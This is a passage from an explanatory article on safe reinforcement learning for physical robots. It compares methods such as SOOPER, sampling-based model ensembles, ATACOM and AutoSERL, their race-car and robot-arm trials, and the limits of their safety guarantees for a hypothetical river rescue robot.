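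In simulation, Wendl and colleagues trained prior policies under slightly wrong physics, then continued training them under the correct physics. They used five tasks, including walking, driving and a Safety Gym task, with five runs each. They averaged the cost of each policy over 128 trips and reported the highest average during training. SOOPER stayed within the limit on all five tasks and earned at least about as much reward as any other method that did so.

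The SOOPER experiments also broke some of the method's assumptions. One test added random errors of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1, which doesn't match the disturbances in the proof, and SOOPER remained safe. Another test halved the size of the target the robot had to find. A prior policy trained on the larger target helped SOOPER learn, while agents that learned their task policy from scratch failed to converge within 200 episodes. An agent whose only backup was to brake also stayed safe but learned more slowly, which on a real robot usually means more trips and therefore more wear.

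The hardware trial of SOOPER used a fast remote-controlled car that received 60 commands a second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. Touching a tyre added the car's kinetic energy at contact to the cost, and each step outside the arena added 1. The prior policy came from a physics-based simulator of the car. Over five runs, SOOPER finished with about twice the prior policy's reward and kept the average cost within the limit throughout.

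The researchers repeated the trial with a prior policy trained on recordings from the real car. They used the policy from the simulator to record 25,000 steps, or about ten minutes of driving, so this trial still needed a safe policy to collect its data. SOOPER again improved on its prior policy and stayed within the limit in five runs.

### Testing each plan in several possible worlds

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the penalty for uncertainty with a set of sampled models. Each model is a complete guess at how the robot and its surroundings behave, and each fits the data so far. A policy may run on the real robot only if its expected cost is below the limit by some margin in every sampled model. For the river robot, one model might have a strong current near the bank and another a hidden channel, and a route would have to be safe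 in both.

The proof relies on at least one sampled model being close to the truth. If each sample has a probability of at least *p* of being close, the probability that all M samples miss is at most (1 − p)^M. To keep this below 5%, the team needs

M ≥ log(0.05)/log(1 − p) samples.

*p* shrinks exponentially with the number of state variables, n. In the paper's formula, *p* = e^(−n(B²/2 + φ)), where B bounds how far the truth is from the team's initial model, and φ increases as the required match gets closer. With seven state variables and both B and φ equal to 1, the team needs about 109,000 models.

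That is an easy case, because the match usually has to be very close. The safety margin the proof requires grows with the square of the number of steps in an episode. On the river, with 60 steps and two position coordinates, a margin of one minute requires a model that predicts each step to within about a five-thousandth of the random noise in the robot's movements. Vignola and colleagues used 30 models in their smaller simulations and five neural networks on the physical robot. They describe the neural-network version as a heuristic that the theorems don't cover.

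They also require each trip to encounter a minimum amount of uncertainty, rather than adding a bonus for uncertain places. If the most rewarding policy already does so, the requirement changes nothing. Training ends when no safe policy can meet the requirement, because the robot then has little left to learn. The final policy is close to the best one the robot could have reached through a series of small, safe changes. A better policy may exist on the far side of an unsafe region, but the robot won't find it. SafeOpt showed the same limitation in tests by Marco and colleagues, where it never left its starting region.

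The hardware trial used the same kind of race car, again with 60 commands a second. The software combined the five latest measurements to allow for delays in the motors and the motion-capture cameras. The researchers first collected 25,000 steps with a safe but mediocre policy and used them to train the models. They then did three runs of 75 learning episodes each. The constraint limited the energy that the car lost in collisions to 15 per episode, which allowed light contact with the tyres.

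The car improved on its prior policy and kept the average cost within the limit. A version that averaged the models' cost estimates, instead of requiring every model to agree that a policy was safe, had higher costs during training. This comparison supports the method's central idea better than the full version's success alone, because both versions started with the same data and models.

Both race-car papers plot the average over several runs, so a bad episode in one run can go unseen. If one of three cars had a collision cost of 40 and the others had none, the average would be 13.3, below the limit of 15. Over 75 episodes, a limit of 15 permits an expected total of 1,125 units of collision energy per run. That total excludes any collisions while the team collected the first 25,000 steps.

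### Limits with a known formula

If the team can write down exactly where the danger lies, the robot doesn't have to learn it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (2024) describes a method called ATACOM, which changes each command before it reaches the motors. The limit has to be a formula, k(s) ≤ 0, that applies to every state s. For example, the river robot might have to stay at least one metre from a deep channel. ATACOM adds a slack variable μ, which is never negative, and keeps

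k(s) + μ = 0.

The slack is the distance the robot has left before it reaches the limit. If the limit is one metre from the channel, a robot three metres away has two metres of slack. The constraint manifold is the set of all combinations of state and slack that satisfy the equation. ATACOM restricts the learning policy to movements along this manifold, so the robot can approach the channel only by using up slack.

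In one dimension, and with the simplest settings, the share of each command that reaches the motors is

μ/√(1 + μ²).

The robot carries out 89% of the command with two metres of slack, 10% with ten centimetres, and none at the limit.

This also weakens commands to move away from the channel, so a robot near the limit may have trouble leaving. In *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore weaken a command only if it would bring the robot closer to the limit. They tested the change on two simulated air-hockey robots and a drone that had to follow a moving target around an obstacle, with 15 runs per experiment. The robots learned faster with the new method. Violations were close to zero with both methods, and were generally lower or similar with the new one except at the beginning of training, when it let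 the robots move more freely.

ATACOM can also bound how far an unexpected push takes the robot over the limit. Let c be the robot's deviation from the constraint manifold, ω the strongest push that the model leaves out, J the largest effect of a unit push on the constraint, and λ the strength of the correction, which has nothing to do with the λ in SOOPER. The proof shows that

rate of change of c²/2 ≤ −λc² + J × ω × |c|.

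The right-hand side is negative whenever |c| is greater than J × ω/λ, so the deviation shrinks until it is no larger than that. If J is 1, λ is 4 per second, and the current can push the robot up to 0.2 metres a second more than the model predicts, then the robot can go over the line by at most five centimetres. The team can draw the line five centimetres further from the channel so that the robot never crosses the real one.

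This is a much stronger guarantee than SOOPER's because it covers the robot's actual path, not just an average. But it requires a good model of how the robot moves, a reliable bound on the current, motors strong enough to make the correction, and a map of the channel, which the river robot doesn't have. If a robot can't stop at once, the method also has to be adjusted to limit its speed as it approaches the line.

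Magliano and colleagues say that their version of ATACOM keeps the original's guarantee if the model and the constraints are perfect. Even in their simulations, the model left out motor torque and the low-level controller, and they suggest these omissions may explain some small violations when the air-hockey robot moved fast. Their version has no hardware results, but the original ATACOM has improved a policy on a physical air-hockey robot, with a second, pre-programmed robot resetting the game between attempts.

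### What the trials counted

Trials of robot manipulation often record how many times the robot had to be interrupted. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two robot arms on six tasks, such as inserting plugs, hanging up objects and opening a drawer. Their system, AutoSERL, compares the arm's position with a single human demonstration. If the arm strays more than two centimetres from the relevant part of the demonstrated path, the software usually steers it back. If the arm gets stuck near the object, the software moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration.

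The arm learned each of the two insertion tasks in eight minutes and succeeded in all 50 test episodes. After the same training time, an earlier method that started with 20 demonstrations but had no interventions succeeded 20 times on one task and never on the other. The three hanging tasks took 25 to 35 minutes, also with 50 successes out of 50.

The number of interventions fell during training, partly because the software turns them off for the rest of training once the arm completes a task with fewer than ten in an episode. After that, the count is zero however the arm behaves. Interventions also differ from violations, because an arm can stray two centimetres from its path without touching anything, or follow the path and still press too hard.

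| Trial | Recorded quantity | How it was measured | Length | Limit set beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thananjeyan and colleagues, surgical robot | Collisions | Neural network using motor currents and joint positions | Three runs | Probability of a future violation |
| Wendl and colleagues, race car | Collision energy and steps outside the arena | Motion capture | Five runs with each prior policy | Expected cost per episode |
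| Vignola and colleagues, race car | Collision energy | Motion capture | Three runs of 75 episodes | Expected cost of 15 per episode |
| Liu and colleagues, robot arms | Interventions | Comparison with a demonstration | 8 to 35 minutes for five of the tasks | None |

None of these teams set a cap on total constraint violation before training. Marco and colleagues also counted their jumping robot's failures without setting a limit on the number, as did *SLowRL* for its walking robot.

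The measurements would also limit how well a team could enforce a cap on total violation. On the surgical robot, a collision that the neural network missed would not appear in the total. Motion capture can measure a race car's speed and position very accurately, but only inside a room with cameras.

### What nobody can check before training

The guarantees for SOOPER and the sampling method depend on calibrated error bands. A team can check the model against held-back data, but this tests it only in situations like those in the data, and the robot needs accurate error bands in places it hasn't visited. If a team measures a river's depth at one-metre intervals, all the measurements can fit a smooth riverbed even if there is a narrow hole between two of the points. The assumed bound on complexity rules out such a hole, but no finite set of measurements can prove that bound. Neural networks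 trained on the same data may also make similar predictions that are all wrong.

A safe prior policy is easier to test, but testing it takes many trips. If a policy completes 75 trips without a serious accident, the team can be 95% confident only that the probability of one is below about 4% per trip. At a rate of 4%, 1,000 trips would lead to about 40 serious accidents. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 trips without a serious accident.

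Those tests would also start from the wrong places, because SOOPER hands control to the prior policy wherever exploration has taken the robot, which may be somewhere the prior policy would never have gone by itself. A policy may have no accidents in thousands of ordinary trips and still be unable to recover from such a place. SOOPER relies on the model to predict whether the prior policy can recover, so an error in the model can make both safeguards fail at once.

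The theory assumes that every episode begins under the same conditions, so the race car must be brought back to the start each time. Vignola and colleagues name manual resets as a limitation of their method, and Wendl and colleagues list learning without resets as an open problem. A reset can return the robot to its starting point, but it doesn't repair damage. A car with a bent axle steers differently, so a model trained on data from before the crash may be inaccurate. The proofs treat the dynamics as fixed, but a violation can change them and make another violation more likely.

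### Rescue robots and robots in water

None of these trials took place in water or involved a rescue. There seems to be no published case of a rescue or water robot learning in the field under a bound on total constraint violation. One benchmark trains drones to follow rivers, but only in simulation.

The race car is the closest physical test of these methods, but its conditions were easier than a river robot's would be. The tyres stayed in place, cameras tracked the car's position and people could easily retrieve it. A river robot would have to estimate its own position while the current moved it. The river might also be higher on the second day of training, so a prior policy from the first day might no longer be safe, and the robot would have no data from the higher water to detect this.
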